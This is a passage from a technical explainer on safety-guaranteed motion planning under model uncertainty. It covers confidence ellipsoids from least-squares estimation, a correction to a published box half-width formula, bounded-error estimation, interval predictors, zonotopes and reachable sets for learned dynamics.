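The planner can close the gap by testing a set that contains all positions during the interval. *Limiting Computation Levels in Prioritized Trajectory Planning with Safety Guarantees* (2024) calculates such sets in advance for a fixed list of manoeuvres, then shifts and rotates them to the vehicle's current position. *ZAPP!* (2024) extends the set at each step halfway towards the sets before and after it. This relies on the path being straight between steps, so a guarantee for a curved path would need an extra margin.

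If a vehicle has top speed v and prediction steps are Δt apart, the vehicle is always within vΔt/2 of its position at the nearest step, because that step is at most half an interval away. The planner can use this distance as a margin around each vehicle. At 9 metres per second, the margin is 4.5 metres for steps of one second, but only 0.45 metres for steps of a tenth of a second. The larger margin would block many usable gaps, which justifies the extra computation for shorter prediction steps even if the car still chooses an action only once a second.

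When the predicted paths are single lines, the planner can check the smallest distance between them over each interval, as in *Search-Based Online Trajectory Planning for Car-like Robots in Highly Dynamic Environments* (2020). *A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) instead adds a variable that accumulates any constraint violation over continuous time. This variable stays constant only if the path is also safe between the steps. Neither check covers model error unless the planner adds a margin for it.

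### Safety as a constraint, value as a ranking

The planner should discard every plan that fails the set test and use the surrogate value only to rank the rest. In the example, the full-speed plan fails at step 5, so the planner chooses the cautious plan even though it earns only 5. The published algorithm of Leurent and colleagues maximises V̂ʳ without this test, but it already computes the boxes that the test needs. With this test as a constraint, a designer can change the reward for speed or the discount factor without recalculating a penalty. Farama's *Source code for highway_env.envs.two_way_env* describes a similar separation in another of the simulator's tasks, overtaking on a road with oncoming traffic, which has a reward signal for progress and a constraint signal for safety.

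Penalties have one advantage over the constraint, which gives the planner no way to choose between plans if they all fail the test. A large penalty still tends to favour the plan whose possible collision comes latest. Massiani and colleagues contrast discounted sums with another kind of value, the smallest clearance along a path, whose sign does show whether the path avoids a collision.

Like the value threshold, the set test covers only the steps that the planner checks. A plan can pass the test at all twelve steps and still leave the car at full speed one metre from a wall, so the planner also needs a condition on the plan's final state.

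## Building the set of possible models from data

The minimum value and the collision test depend on the real system being inside the uncertainty set. Leurent and colleagues estimate the parameters from observed motion and keep every value that the observations leave plausible, instead of fixing the set by hand.

### The regression

They assume that the matrix in the equation of motion has the form

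A(θ) = A + θ₁φ₁ + … + θ_dφ_d

The designer supplies the matrix A and the *features* φ₁ to φ_d, which are also matrices, so only the d numbers θᵢ are unknown. In the simpler of their two test problems, a machine moves across a surface whose friction differs between the x and y directions. Its speed along x obeys

dvₓ/dt = −θₓvₓ + uₓ

plus a disturbance. The feature for θₓ is a matrix of zeros with a single −1, in the row and column that belong to vₓ.

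The model of the drivers at the intersection needs more preparation. Its acceleration equation already has the right form, because each parameter multiplies something the planner can observe, such as the difference between the driver's speed and the speed limit. But the steering equations contain sines and products with the driver's speed. Leurent and colleagues replace the sines with straight-line approximations around the lane centre and treat the speed as one more uncertain parameter with constant bounds. With three other cars, estimating the whole matrix instead of the driver parameters would raise the number of unknowns from 15 to 144.

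At each step the planner observes the state xₙ exactly and its rate of change with some noise. After subtracting the terms it already knows, it is left with a linear regression:

yₙ = Φₙθ + ηₙ

The columns of Φₙ are φ₁xₙ to φ_dxₙ, and ηₙ combines the measurement noise with the disturbance. The estimate θ̂ minimises the sum over all steps of

(yₙ − Φₙθ)ᵀW⁻¹(yₙ − Φₙθ)

plus a penalty λ‖θ‖². The matrix W describes the size of the noise, and the penalty ensures a unique answer even before there are enough data. The solution is

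θ̂ = G⁻¹(Φ₁ᵀW⁻¹y₁ + … + Φ_NᵀW⁻¹y_N)

G = λI + Φ₁ᵀW⁻¹Φ₁ + … + Φ_NᵀW⁻¹Φ_N

G measures how much the data reveal about each parameter. In the friction problem it is diagonal, and its entry for θₓ is λ plus the sum of vₓ²/σ² over all measurements, where σ is the noise level. Fast motion therefore reveals more about friction than slow motion, and motion along x reveals nothing about friction along y.

### The confidence ellipsoid

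Leurent and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖_G ≤ β(δ)

β(δ) = √(2 ln(√det G / (δ√det(λI)))) + √(λd) S

Here ‖e‖_G stands for √(eᵀGe), and S is a limit, known in advance, on the absolute value of every parameter. The parameters that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in directions where the data are informative and wide in the others.

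Suppose the machine moves along x at 1 metre per second and never along y. The noise level is 0.1, λ and S are both 1, and δ is 0.1. The ellipsoid then has these half-widths:

| Measurements | β | Half-width for θₓ | Half-width for θ_y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| 1 | 4.45 | 0.44 | 4.45 |
| 10 | 4.81 | 0.15 | 4.81 |
| 100 | 5.13 | 0.051 | 5.13 |
| 1,000 | 5.43 | 0.017 | 5.43 |

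The ellipsoid widens slowly as the confidence level rises because δ appears inside a logarithm. After 100 measurements, reducing δ from one in ten to one in a million makes it 46% wider.

### Why the bound holds at every step

The error of the estimate has two parts:

θ̂ − θ = G⁻¹Z − λG⁻¹θ

where Z is the sum of ΦₙᵀW⁻¹ηₙ over all steps so far. The second part arises because the penalty pulls the estimate towards zero. Its size in the G-norm is at most √(λd) S, which is the last term of β. The first part comes from the noise, and its size is √(ZᵀG⁻¹Z). This expression is called *self-normalised* because the matrix G that scales the noise comes from the same data.

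Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved the bound for one measured number per step, and Leurent and colleagues extended it to several. The proof constructs a quantity that behaves like the money of a gambler who can't expect to win. For any fixed vector z, let

M(z) = exp(zᵀZ − ½zᵀ(G − λI)z)

M(z) starts at 1, and the condition on the noise ensures that its expected next value is never above its current one. Averaging M(z) over a Gaussian distribution of z with covariance I/λ preserves this property and gives a closed formula:

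M = √(det(λI)/det G) · exp(½ZᵀG⁻¹Z)

The expected value of M is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality M exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking the logarithm of M ≤ 1/δ and rearranging gives the first term of β.

To cover all steps at once, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply the argument at the first step where the bound fails, if there is one. A gambler can't turn a losing game into a winning one by choosing when to leave, so the expected value of M is still at most 1 at that step. The probability that the bound ever fails is therefore at most δ.

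The planner needs this stronger result because it computes a new set at every step and uses that set to decide when to act. If the car waits until the set is small enough and then crosses, a bound that holds only for a number of measurements fixed in advance may not hold at that moment. A cruder solution is to divide δ among the time steps, but the bound then depends on the total number of steps. The formula for β depends on time only through G, so the set does not widen during steps that provide no information.

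The measurements don't have to be independent. Each state depends on earlier disturbances and on actions the planner chose based on earlier data. The proof allows for this as long as Φₙ is fixed before the noise ηₙ occurs. This is true in the simulations, where the planner receives exact positions. If the positions were noisy, the same sensor error would enter both Φₙ and ηₙ, and the proof would no longer apply.

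### What the noise has to satisfy

The theorem requires *sub-Gaussian* noise, meaning that for every vector u

E[exp(uᵀη)] ≤ exp(½uᵀWu)

Such noise averages zero, and large values are about as rare as under a Gaussian with covariance W, or rarer. In one dimension, any noise that averages zero and stays between −a and a satisfies the condition with W = a². The errors of a sensor that is usually accurate but occasionally far off may satisfy it only with a very large W, and then the set shrinks slowly. The designer has to know W. If the real noise level is twice the assumed one, the noise part of the ellipsoid is only half as wide as it should be.

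For the estimate, the disturbance has to be random, average zero and be independent from one moment to the next. For the predictions, it also has to stay within known limits at all times. A Gaussian disturbance can meet the conditions for the estimate but not for the predictions, because its values have no limits.

A steady push can bias the estimate even when it stays within the assumed limits. Suppose the machine is on a slight slope that adds 0.1 to its acceleration along x, and the assumed limits are ±0.1. The regression attributes the push to lower friction, so the estimate of θₓ settles 0.1 below the real value. After about 25 measurements, the ellipsoid no longer contains the real friction, and further data only shrink it around the wrong value.

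### From the ellipsoid to a box

The prediction equations require a polytope, a flat-sided shape defined by its corners, so they can't use the ellipsoid directly. The simplest choice is a box, which has 2ᵈ corners for d parameters. That gives 32 corners for one driver's five parameters and 32,768 for three drivers together.

In the main text, Leurent and colleagues enclose the ellipsoid in a cube around θ̂ and give the cube's half-width as √(β/λ_max(G)), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of G. The published conference version and Leurent's thesis print the same expression. A short calculation shows that this half-width is too small.

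Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue g, the inequality gθ² ≤ β² limits the error θ to β/√g. The ellipsoid is therefore longest where the eigenvalue is smallest, and a cube that encloses it needs a half-width of β/√λ_min(G). For example, if β = 2 and G = diag(100, 1), the data constrain the first parameter far more tightly than the second. The printed formula gives a half-width of √(2/100) ≈ 0.14, but the cube needs 2/√1 = 2.

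| Construction | Half-width for the first parameter | Half-width for the second parameter | Contains the ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed cube, √(β/λ_max) | 0.14 | 0.14 | No |
| Corrected cube, β/√λ_min | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Box from the appendix, β/√g on each axis | 0.2 | 2 | Yes |

The printed cube is too narrow even for the well-measured parameter. This happens whenever β is greater than 1, which is the case for any δ below 0.6. If the noise is Gaussian and the penalty negligible, the two errors in this example have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The printed cube then contains both real parameters about 9% of the time, compared with 95% for the corrected cube.

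The printed formula is probably a mistake. The thesis describes the construction as a sphere around the ellipsoid and a cube around the sphere, which gives β/√λ_min, and the performance proof in the paper uses the same value. But the published algorithm uses the printed formula in its estimation step, so implementing it as written gives a set that is too small.

In the friction problem, this mistake could cause a collision. Suppose the second parameter is the friction along y, estimated at 1 but actually 0.2. This error is well inside the ellipsoid, but the printed cube only allows values from 0.86 to 1.14. If the machine coasts along y at 1 metre per second, the planner predicts it will travel between 0.79 and 0.96 metres in two seconds. It would actually travel 1.65 metres, so it hits an obstacle 1.2 metres away that the plan appeared to avoid. With the corrected half-width, and friction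 restricted to non-negative values, the planner would predict between 0.33 and 2 metres and reject the plan.

Even if every step after the conversion were correct, the inclusion property would still fail for the real system, because that system is not among the models in the small cube.

The appendix of the paper gives a tighter construction with the right half-widths. The planner first finds the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G by writing G = PDP⁻¹, where the columns of P are perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1 and the diagonal matrix D holds the eigenvalues. It then builds a box with half-width β/√Dᵢᵢ along the i-th eigenvector. The corners are

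θ̂ + βPD^(−1/2)h

for every vector h whose entries are all 1 or −1. In the example, this box has a tenth of the area of the corrected cube.

Two errors in the source formulas can affect an implementation. The appendix prints P⁻¹ instead of P in the formula for the corners. This makes no difference if G is diagonal, but otherwise it can turn the box the wrong way, with its long side across the ellipsoid. The thesis has √β instead of β, which would be correct only if β were a limit on the squared norm.

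### What the data may never reveal

The ellipsoid shrinks in every direction only if the data keep providing information about every parameter, a condition called *persistent excitation*. Leurent and colleagues require the smallest eigenvalue of ΦₙᵀW⁻¹Φₙ to stay above some positive constant from a certain step on. The smallest eigenvalue of G then grows in proportion to the number of measurements N, while β² grows only as log N. The largest half-width therefore falls roughly as √(log N/N), so ten times as much data reduces it to about a third.

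This version of the condition is strict because every measurement must be informative about every parameter. When a machine reverses direction along y, its speed along y is momentarily zero, and a measurement taken then gives no information about θ_y. *Robust-Adaptive Interval Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (Leurent, Efimov and Maillard, 2020) uses a weaker condition on the total information gathered over a time window of fixed length. Moving back and forth satisfies it if the window is long enough.

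Traffic can violate even the weaker condition. A driver travelling at the speed limit in the middle of an empty lane has no speed difference to make up, no car ahead to brake for and no deviation to correct. All five parameters multiply zero, so the planner could watch this driver for an hour without learning how hard they brake. If the planner then considers pulling out in front of them, the plan's safety depends on how hard the driver brakes, and the only information about that is the range the designer assumed.

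A controller can deliberately choose actions that help reveal unknown parameters. *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) adds persistent excitation as a constraint on the chosen actions, which makes the set of possible parameters shrink to the true ones. That may be acceptable for a machine testing its own actuators, but forcing another driver to brake to measure the reaction is dangerous. Leurent and colleagues reject random exploration where failures are unacceptable, and accept that some parameters will stay uncertain. This uncertainty does not affect a plan that keeps those parameters multiplied by zero, so the planner is cautious only about manoeuvres that would provoke a reaction it has not seen.

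### Keeping what earlier sets ruled out

In the friction table, the half-width for θ_y grows from 3.56 to 5.43 even though the planner learns nothing about θ_y. The measurements along x increase det G, which increases β and stretches the ellipsoid along y. A later ellipsoid may therefore readmit values that an earlier one excluded.

The planner can prevent this by keeping only the parameters that lie in the designer's initial range and in every set built so far. In the example, S is 1, so θ_y stays between −1 and 1. The intersection still contains the real parameters with probability 1 − δ, because the bound holds at all steps at once.

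*Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) uses this approach with a different estimation bound. It first encloses each set in an axis-aligned box, because intersecting two such boxes only requires comparing their limits. The algorithm in the main paper by Leurent and colleagues recomputes the set from all the data at every step and does not intersect it with earlier sets.

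Intersecting parameter sets makes mistakes permanent. If rain makes the road slippery, the new friction may lie outside the intersection, and no later measurement can restore it. The planner can sometimes detect this because no parameters remain, and a similar consistency test can reject a wrong model structure.

### Bounded errors and expert ranges

An older approach, *set-membership* or bounded-error estimation, replaces the probabilities with a hard limit on the noise. Each measurement rules out every parameter that would require noise above the limit. *Auto-Optimization with Active Learning in Uncertain Environment* (2025) calls the remaining parameters "non-falsified" and intersects the set of them with the previous set after each step.

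In the friction problem, with noise of at most 0.1 and a speed of 1 metre per second, each measurement gives an interval for θₓ that is 0.2 wide. If the noise limit is correct, the real value must lie in all of these intervals, even on the slope. There, the constant push produces the same interval every time, with the real friction at its edge, so further measurements do not shrink the set, but it still contains the real value.

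If the noise is independent and uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, bounded-error estimation is also much more precise. The intersection of N intervals has an average half-width of 0.2/(N + 1), which is about 0.002 after 100 measurements. The ellipsoid's half-width after 100 measurements is 0.051, and it would still be 0.03 if the planner used the exact variance of the uniform noise. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) concerns the same fast rate in systems where the state and the control multiply each other. At this rate, reaching an error of ε takes roughly 1/ε measurements, while least squares usually needs about 1/ε².

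The fast rate depends on noise that often comes close to its limit. If the designer assumes a limit of 0.2 when the real one is 0.1, the half-width in the example never falls below 0.1, even with unlimited measurements. If the assumed limit is too low, the set may exclude the real parameters. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) proves a convergence rate for a class of nonlinear systems and also assumes independent disturbances. Independence is necessary only for the rate, since a correct limit is enough to keep the real parameters in the set.

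In their second 2020 paper, Leurent and colleagues combine least squares with hard limits on the noise, which also lets them allow for noisy positions. Their limit on the estimation error is proportional to the largest possible noise and does not fall over time, because noise that always pushes in the same direction does not average out. The set can shrink only because successive estimates have different centres and the algorithm intersects the regions around them.

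Newer work reduces the difference between the two approaches. Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, extend set-membership estimation to sub-Gaussian noise without a hard limit, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability. *Gray-Box Optimization using Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty* (2026) keeps least squares but uses a 2026 bound that improves on the one by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. It also restricts the estimate to parameter values that the designer considers possible.

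A range that experts fix in advance needs no data and no assumptions about measurement noise. It applies from the start and can include behaviour too rare to appear in a short observation. The planner in a highway driving example from Leurent's thesis takes such a range as given. The range never adapts, so a car following a patient driver would still have to plan for the most aggressive driver in the range.

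The estimated set also relies on expert judgement, because the designer chooses the features, the noise level and the limit S. If the planner predicts with a neural network without such a list of features, it can instead derive safety margins from the network's prediction errors on data held back from training.

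## Predicting every state the system could reach

To test a plan, the planner has to work out which states its possible parameters could lead to. The *reachable set* at time t contains every state the system could be in at that time if it followed the plan under some parameters and disturbances from the uncertainty set. Its *interval hull* is the smallest box that contains it, defined by the lowest and highest value of each state variable.

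Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) point out in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* that, for many types of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state. Planners therefore work with approximations. An *over-approximation* contains the whole reachable set, so if it contains no collision, no collision is possible. An *under-approximation* lies inside the reachable set, so it can prove that a collision is possible but not that a plan is safe.

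### Why simulations miss states

Leurent, Efimov and colleagues (2019), in *Interval Prediction for Continuous-Time Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, use an example with a single state variable:

dx/dt = −θx + d

Here x could be the speed of a machine, θ its friction and d a small push. The friction lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the push between −0.1 and 0.1, and x starts between 1.0 and 1.1. Friction pulls x towards zero. In the long run x stays between −0.2 and 0.2, because a constant push of 0.1 balances the weakest friction at x = 0.2.

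Random simulations fall far short of this limit. Suppose every run uses the weakest friction and draws a new random push every tenth of a second. The pushes mostly cancel out, so x has a standard deviation of about 0.018, and the highest value in a thousand runs is around 0.06. The real limit is eleven standard deviations from zero, so a million runs would not reach it either. A machine on a slight slope would reach it, because the push always has the same direction.

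Simulating only the extreme parameter values is not safe either. If θ is constant, the lowest value x can have after 5 seconds is −0.109, at a θ of about 0.64. The extremes, 0.5 and 1.5, give −0.101 and −0.066.

### The simple predictor

An *interval predictor* calculates a lower bound x̲ and an upper bound x̄ on the state without simulating individual trajectories. The simplest version finds the lowest and highest rates of change anywhere in the current box, then moves the lower bound at the lowest rate and the upper bound at the highest. The inclusion property holds because the real state is in the box, so it can't fall faster than the lower bound or rise faster than the upper one.

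In the example, as long as both bounds are positive, the equations are

dx̲/dt = −1.5x̄ − 0.1

dx̄/dt = −0.5x̲ + 0.1

The predicted interval is too wide because the lower bound's rate depends on the upper bound. At the start, the lower bound is 1.0 and falls at 1.75 per second, the fastest rate for a state at 1.1, although a state at 1.0 can fall at no more than 1.6. The lower bound always falls at the highest rate in the box and the upper bound at the lowest, so the predicted interval can never narrow, even though friction pulls the real trajectories together.

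After about 0.6 seconds the lower bound turns negative. The second equation then becomes dx̄/dt = −1.5x̲ + 0.1, and the width w = x̄ − x̲ obeys

dw/dt = 1.5w + 0.2

From then on the width doubles at least every 0.46 seconds. More data about θ would not solve the problem, because even if the planner knew that θ was exactly 1, the width would still follow dw/dt = w + 0.2 and grow exponentially. In earlier work, Leurent and colleagues split the parameter set and the state box into smaller pieces, but this only delayed the divergence and required a lot of computation.

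### The improved predictor

The 2019 predictor separates the part of the motion that the planner knows from the part that it does not. It writes the system matrix as

A(θ) = A₀ + λ₁ΔA₁ + … + λ_MΔA_M

where A₀ is a fixed central matrix, the ΔAᵢ are the corners of a polytope around it, and the unknown weights λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. For any matrix or vector M, let M⁺ be M with its negative entries replaced by 0, and let M⁻ = M⁺ − M, which holds the sizes of the negative entries. With ΔA₊ as the sum of all ΔAᵢ⁺ and ΔA₋ as the sum of all ΔAᵢ⁻, the bounds follow

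dx̲/dt = A₀x̲ − ΔA₊x̲⁻ − ΔA₋x̄⁺ + Bu + D⁺ω̲ − D⁻ω̄

dx̄/dt = A₀x̄ + ΔA₊x̄⁺ + ΔA₋x̲⁻ + Bu + D⁺ω̄ − D⁻ω̲

where ω̲ and ω̄ are the limits on the disturbance. Each bound now moves under A₀ from its own position, and only the deviation from A₀ uses the worst case in the box.

For the example, Leurent and colleagues choose A₀ = −1.5, so ΔA₊ = 1 and ΔA₋ = 0. The upper bound follows dx̄/dt = −0.5x̄ + 0.1 and settles at 0.2. The lower bound follows dx̲/dt = −1.5x̲ − 0.1 while it is positive and dx̲/dt = −0.5x̲ − 0.1 afterwards, so it settles at −0.2.

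| Time in seconds | Simple predictor | Improved predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 to 1.10 | 1.00 to 1.10 |
| 1 | −0.68 to 1.24 | 0.17 to 0.75 |
| 2 | −4.49 to 4.61 | −0.01 to 0.53 |
| 5 | −416 to 416 | −0.16 to 0.27 |

If θ can change over time, the improved bounds are the exact limits of the reachable set at every moment. If θ is constant, the lower bound is somewhat lower than necessary for a while. After 5 seconds it is −0.16, but the lowest possible value is −0.11. The final range of ±0.2 is tight in both cases.

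#### Why the real state stays inside

The proof requires A₀ to be a *Metzler* matrix, meaning that no entry off its main diagonal is negative. In such a system, raising one state variable never lowers another.

Let e = x − x̲ be the gap between the real state and the lower bound. Subtracting the two equations of motion gives

de/dt = A₀e + r

where r collects the differences between the real uncertain terms and the worst-case terms in the predictor. As long as the real state is inside the box, no entry of r is negative. All gaps start at zero or above. Suppose one of them shrinks to zero. Its own diagonal term then vanishes, the other gaps can only push it up because A₀ is Metzler, and r can only push it up too. The gap therefore can't become negative, and the same argument works for the upper bound.

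Driving models do not satisfy the condition directly. A driver who is further forward is closer to the car ahead and brakes harder, which gives A₀ a negative off-diagonal entry. Leurent and colleagues therefore use the eigenvectors of A₀ as coordinates. If A₀ has a full set of eigenvectors and real eigenvalues, it is diagonal in these coordinates, and every diagonal matrix is Metzler. The planner predicts in these coordinates and converts the box back at the end, which adds some slack because a box in one set of coordinates is tilted in the other.

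The eigenvalues must be real, although Leurent and colleagues wrote in 2020 that any diagonalisable matrix would do. For the steering equations, a short calculation shows that this requires θ₅ ≥ 4θ₄, where θ₄ sets how strongly the driver corrects the car's position in the lane and θ₅ how strongly they correct its heading. If θ₅ is smaller, the car weaves from side to side around the lane centre. When no suitable coordinates exist, the 2020 paper falls back on the simple predictor.

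#### Whether the bounds stay useful

The inclusion proof does not limit how wide the box becomes. Leurent and colleagues provide a separate test for that, using a list of *linear matrix inequalities* that standard optimisation software can check. If the software finds matrices that satisfy them, the bounds stay finite whenever the disturbance limits do. The proof of this result uses a function of the two bounds that behaves like energy and decreases whenever the bounds are large. The function weights positive and negative values differently because the predictor's equations change when a bound crosses zero.

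Subtracting the predictor's two equations gives a simpler check. Once every lower bound is negative and every upper bound positive, the width follows

dw/dt = (A₀ + ΔA₊ + ΔA₋)w + |D|(ω̄ − ω̲)

where |D| contains the absolute values of the entries of D. The width settles if all eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets have negative real parts. In the example this matrix is −1.5 + 1 = −0.5.

The result depends on the choice of A₀. The 2020 algorithm centres A₀ on the estimated parameters. In the example, that would make A₀ = −1 and ΔA₊ = ΔA₋ = 0.5, so the matrix in brackets would be 0 and the width would grow by 0.2 per second indefinitely.

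The printed formulas also lose accuracy when there are many parameters. The proof uses the bounds 0 and 1 on each weight λᵢ, but not the constraint that the weights sum to 1. It therefore sums the deviations of all 2ᵈ corners, when the largest deviation in each entry would be enough. For an entry that depends on one parameter, this overstates the uncertainty by a factor of two when there are two parameters and by a factor of 16 when there are five. An implementation that takes the largest deviation instead gets tighter boxes and keeps the guarantee, because the inclusion property still holds.

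A designer who knows more about the disturbance can narrow the long-run bounds further. Leurent shows this for a system with known parameters and a disturbance with known frequencies. If θ is 0.5, a push that oscillates about once a second moves x by about 0.016 in the long run, compared with 0.2 for a constant push of the same size.

### On the highway

Leurent and colleagues tested both predictors in a highway simulation. The car had to predict another driver's movement over two seconds, knowing only the ranges of that driver's five parameters. The simple predictor's interval quickly spread over the whole road, which left the car no room to manoeuvre. The improved predictor's interval stayed narrow enough for the car to plan to overtake.

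The width of the interval depended on the car's plan. The interval was narrow while the other vehicle was alone in its lane, because its driver had nothing to react to. When the car cut in front of it, the interval grew both along and across the road, because the predictor had to allow for every reaction in the parameter set.

In another scene, the designers assumed that a driver in the middle lane might stay there or return to the right lane but would not move left. The car then overtook only on the left, without any rule requiring this. These results come from individual scenes and don't include collision counts. The bounds apply to the linearised driving model, and the predictor does not account for that model's approximation error.

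### Boxes, zonotopes and the wrapping effect

To compute a box for the sixteen state variables at the intersection, the predictor solves 32 equations. This is about as much work as simulating two trajectories, so a planner can do it for thousands of plans. The drawback is the *wrapping effect*, the error that builds up when a program repeatedly encloses a set in a shape that does not fit it.

JuliaReach's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, part of the documentation for a reachability software package, illustrates it with a rotating square. Turning a square by 45 degrees and drawing an upright box around it makes it √2 times as wide. After eight such steps the real square is back where it started, but the predicted one is 16 times as wide. Smaller steps make this worse. With 360 steps of one degree, the predicted square ends up about 480 times as wide. A planner that shortens its prediction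 steps to catch collisions between them can therefore lose accuracy if it draws a new box at every step. (The scalar example involves no wrapping, because in one dimension the reachable set is itself an interval.)

A *zonotope* avoids the problem for rotations. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to g_p, called generators, and contains every point

c + α₁g₁ + … + α_pg_p

with each αᵢ between −1 and 1. To apply a matrix to a zonotope, the program multiplies the centre and each generator by it, so a rotated zonotope is exactly another zonotope. To add a disturbance, it appends the disturbance's generators to the list. The list therefore gets longer. With sixteen state variables and one new generator per variable at every tenth of a second, a twelve-second prediction accumulates 1,920 generators. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven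 Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) avoids some of this growth by calculating how far the set extends in selected directions instead of storing the full sum.

Most programs shorten the list from time to time by enclosing some of the generators in a box, which brings back part of the wrapping effect. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) either boxes each surplus generator or absorbs it into the remaining ones by lengthening them, whichever is expected to cause less growth in the next prediction step. It gave tighter sets than the established methods in almost all of the eleven nonlinear test scenarios and took about 10% longer on average.

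Unknown parameters cause a different difficulty because the program has to apply a whole set of matrices at once. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the example of a car that turns at an unknown constant rate. Its possible positions form a curved region, and any box or zonotope around them also includes the space inside the curve. A *polynomial zonotope* can bend because its terms may contain products of the coefficients αᵢ. It also labels each coefficient, so the program can treat the parameter as the same unknown at every step. In the earlier example, where an unknown constant θ multiplies the state twice, the result stays θ², which cannot be negative. On two test systems, including a nine-dimensional model of a vehicle platoon, this method gave tighter sets than its competitors, but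 finding the extent of a polynomial zonotope requires a separate optimisation.

Leurent chose intervals over zonotopes because they are simpler to implement and faster to compute.

### Tubes around a reference path

Some planners calculate in advance a fixed region around a reference path and rely on a feedback controller to keep the machine inside it. During planning, they only have to move the path and keep this *tube* clear of obstacles. Feedback can make the tube much narrower than the range predicted without feedback. In the scalar example, a controller that adds −1.5x to the motion reduces the long-run range from ±0.2 to ±0.05.

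Shen and Chou (2026) write in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that such methods give strong guarantees for nonlinear systems but typically assume a fixed controller and need slow calculations beforehand. A tube also covers only the machine under control. The car's feedback controller can't control other drivers, so the car still has to predict their reachable sets.

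### Nonlinear systems

For linear systems with known parameters, a program can avoid wrapping by calculating each set from the initial set instead of the previous one. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues note in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* that no wrapping-free algorithm exists for nonlinear systems.

A common method replaces the nonlinear equations with a linear approximation around a point in the current set, uses it to compute the next set, and enlarges that set by a bound on the approximation error. The error grows with the size of the set, so overestimating one set makes the overestimate in the next one larger. Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces reduces the error, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of dimensions. *Taylor models* represent the set by a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the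 remaining error, including the error from numerical integration.

| Method | Tightness | Cost | Loss from repeated enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval predictor | Exact in the scalar example, poor for tilted or curved sets | Two equations per state variable | Can be severe if variables rotate into each other |
| Zonotope | Exact for known linear motion | Grows with the number of generators | Returns when the program shortens the list |
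| Polynomial zonotope | Can follow curved sets and constant parameters | Higher, and bounds need an optimisation | Smaller, but shortening the list still adds slack |
| Tube around a path | Depends on the feedback controller | Mostly before planning | None during planning if the tube is fixed |
| Taylor model | Good for small sets and short horizons | Grows with the polynomial's order and the dimension | Grows over long horizons |

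### Reachable sets for learned dynamics

When a neural network predicts the motion, calculating the exact reachable set is usually intractable, so programs bound the network's outputs instead. Early methods calculated one set for the network and another for the physical system, and passed boxes between the two calculations. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that the errors often compounded rapidly because of the wrapping effect. A program can avoid drawing a new box after each step by treating several steps as one large function, as *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes.

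Shen and Chou made such calculations fast enough to run inside a planner. They use Taylor models for known equations and linear upper and lower bounds for neural networks, and pass the linear terms from one to the other so that the program tracks how the state variables depend on each other. Their method was about 100 times faster than one that bounds all steps jointly, and its bounds were only slightly looser. A tool that uses only intervals was slightly faster on the equations of a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone), but up to 95% of its predicted sets were infinitely large.

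For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, a prediction over 100 steps took 0.2 seconds. The predicted position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated trajectories. The ratio to the true reachable set is probably lower, because simulations underestimate the size of that set. A robot arm with ten joints was harder to predict accurately. The predicted range of the hand's position along one axis was 0.84 wide, compared with 0.48 in the simulations, and splitting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced it only to 0.74.

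Long predictions remain a problem. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon fivefold for a quadrotor with a neural controller, 42% of the predictions became infinitely large, and the median volume of the rest was 18.6 times that of the simulated sets. Splitting the initial set into eight pieces reduced these figures to 24% and 6.2.

Shen and Chou made the reachable sets smaller by penalizing large sets while training the network, which lowered its ordinary accuracy only slightly. Their planner then ran about ten times a second on a real robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block. In simulations with large disturbances, it succeeded more often than a planner that did not use the sets. But its search penalizes plans whose predicted set includes a collision without ruling them out, so the chosen plan still needs a separate safety check.

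These sets contain every state the network predicts for the given starting states. They do not cover the difference between the network and the real robot, so a network with a large model error can produce a small, correctly calculated set that does not contain the robot's real state. Shen and Chou suggest enlarging the sets by a measured bound on that error.

In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimate reachable sets without equations of motion. They train a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on recorded trajectories and use its reconstruction error to decide which states count as reachable. They use further data to set the error threshold so that, with high probability, the chance of excluding a reachable state stays below a chosen limit. In tests on three nonlinear systems, the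 share of missed states stayed below that limit. This guarantee is weaker than the inclusion property because some reachable states may still lie outside the set. A search over many plans could therefore favour plans whose collisions the set misses.

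## Searching for a plan with worst-case values

Once the planner can predict a box for every step, it can compute the surrogate value of any plan. At the intersection it has about a second to choose among 531,441 plans, so it needs to find a good one without evaluating them all.

The usual shortcut is dynamic programming, which gives each state s a value v(s):

v(s) = max over a of [R(s) + γv(s′)]

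where s′ is the state that action a leads to. This saves work because all plans that reach the same state share the same best continuation, so the planner has to find it only once.

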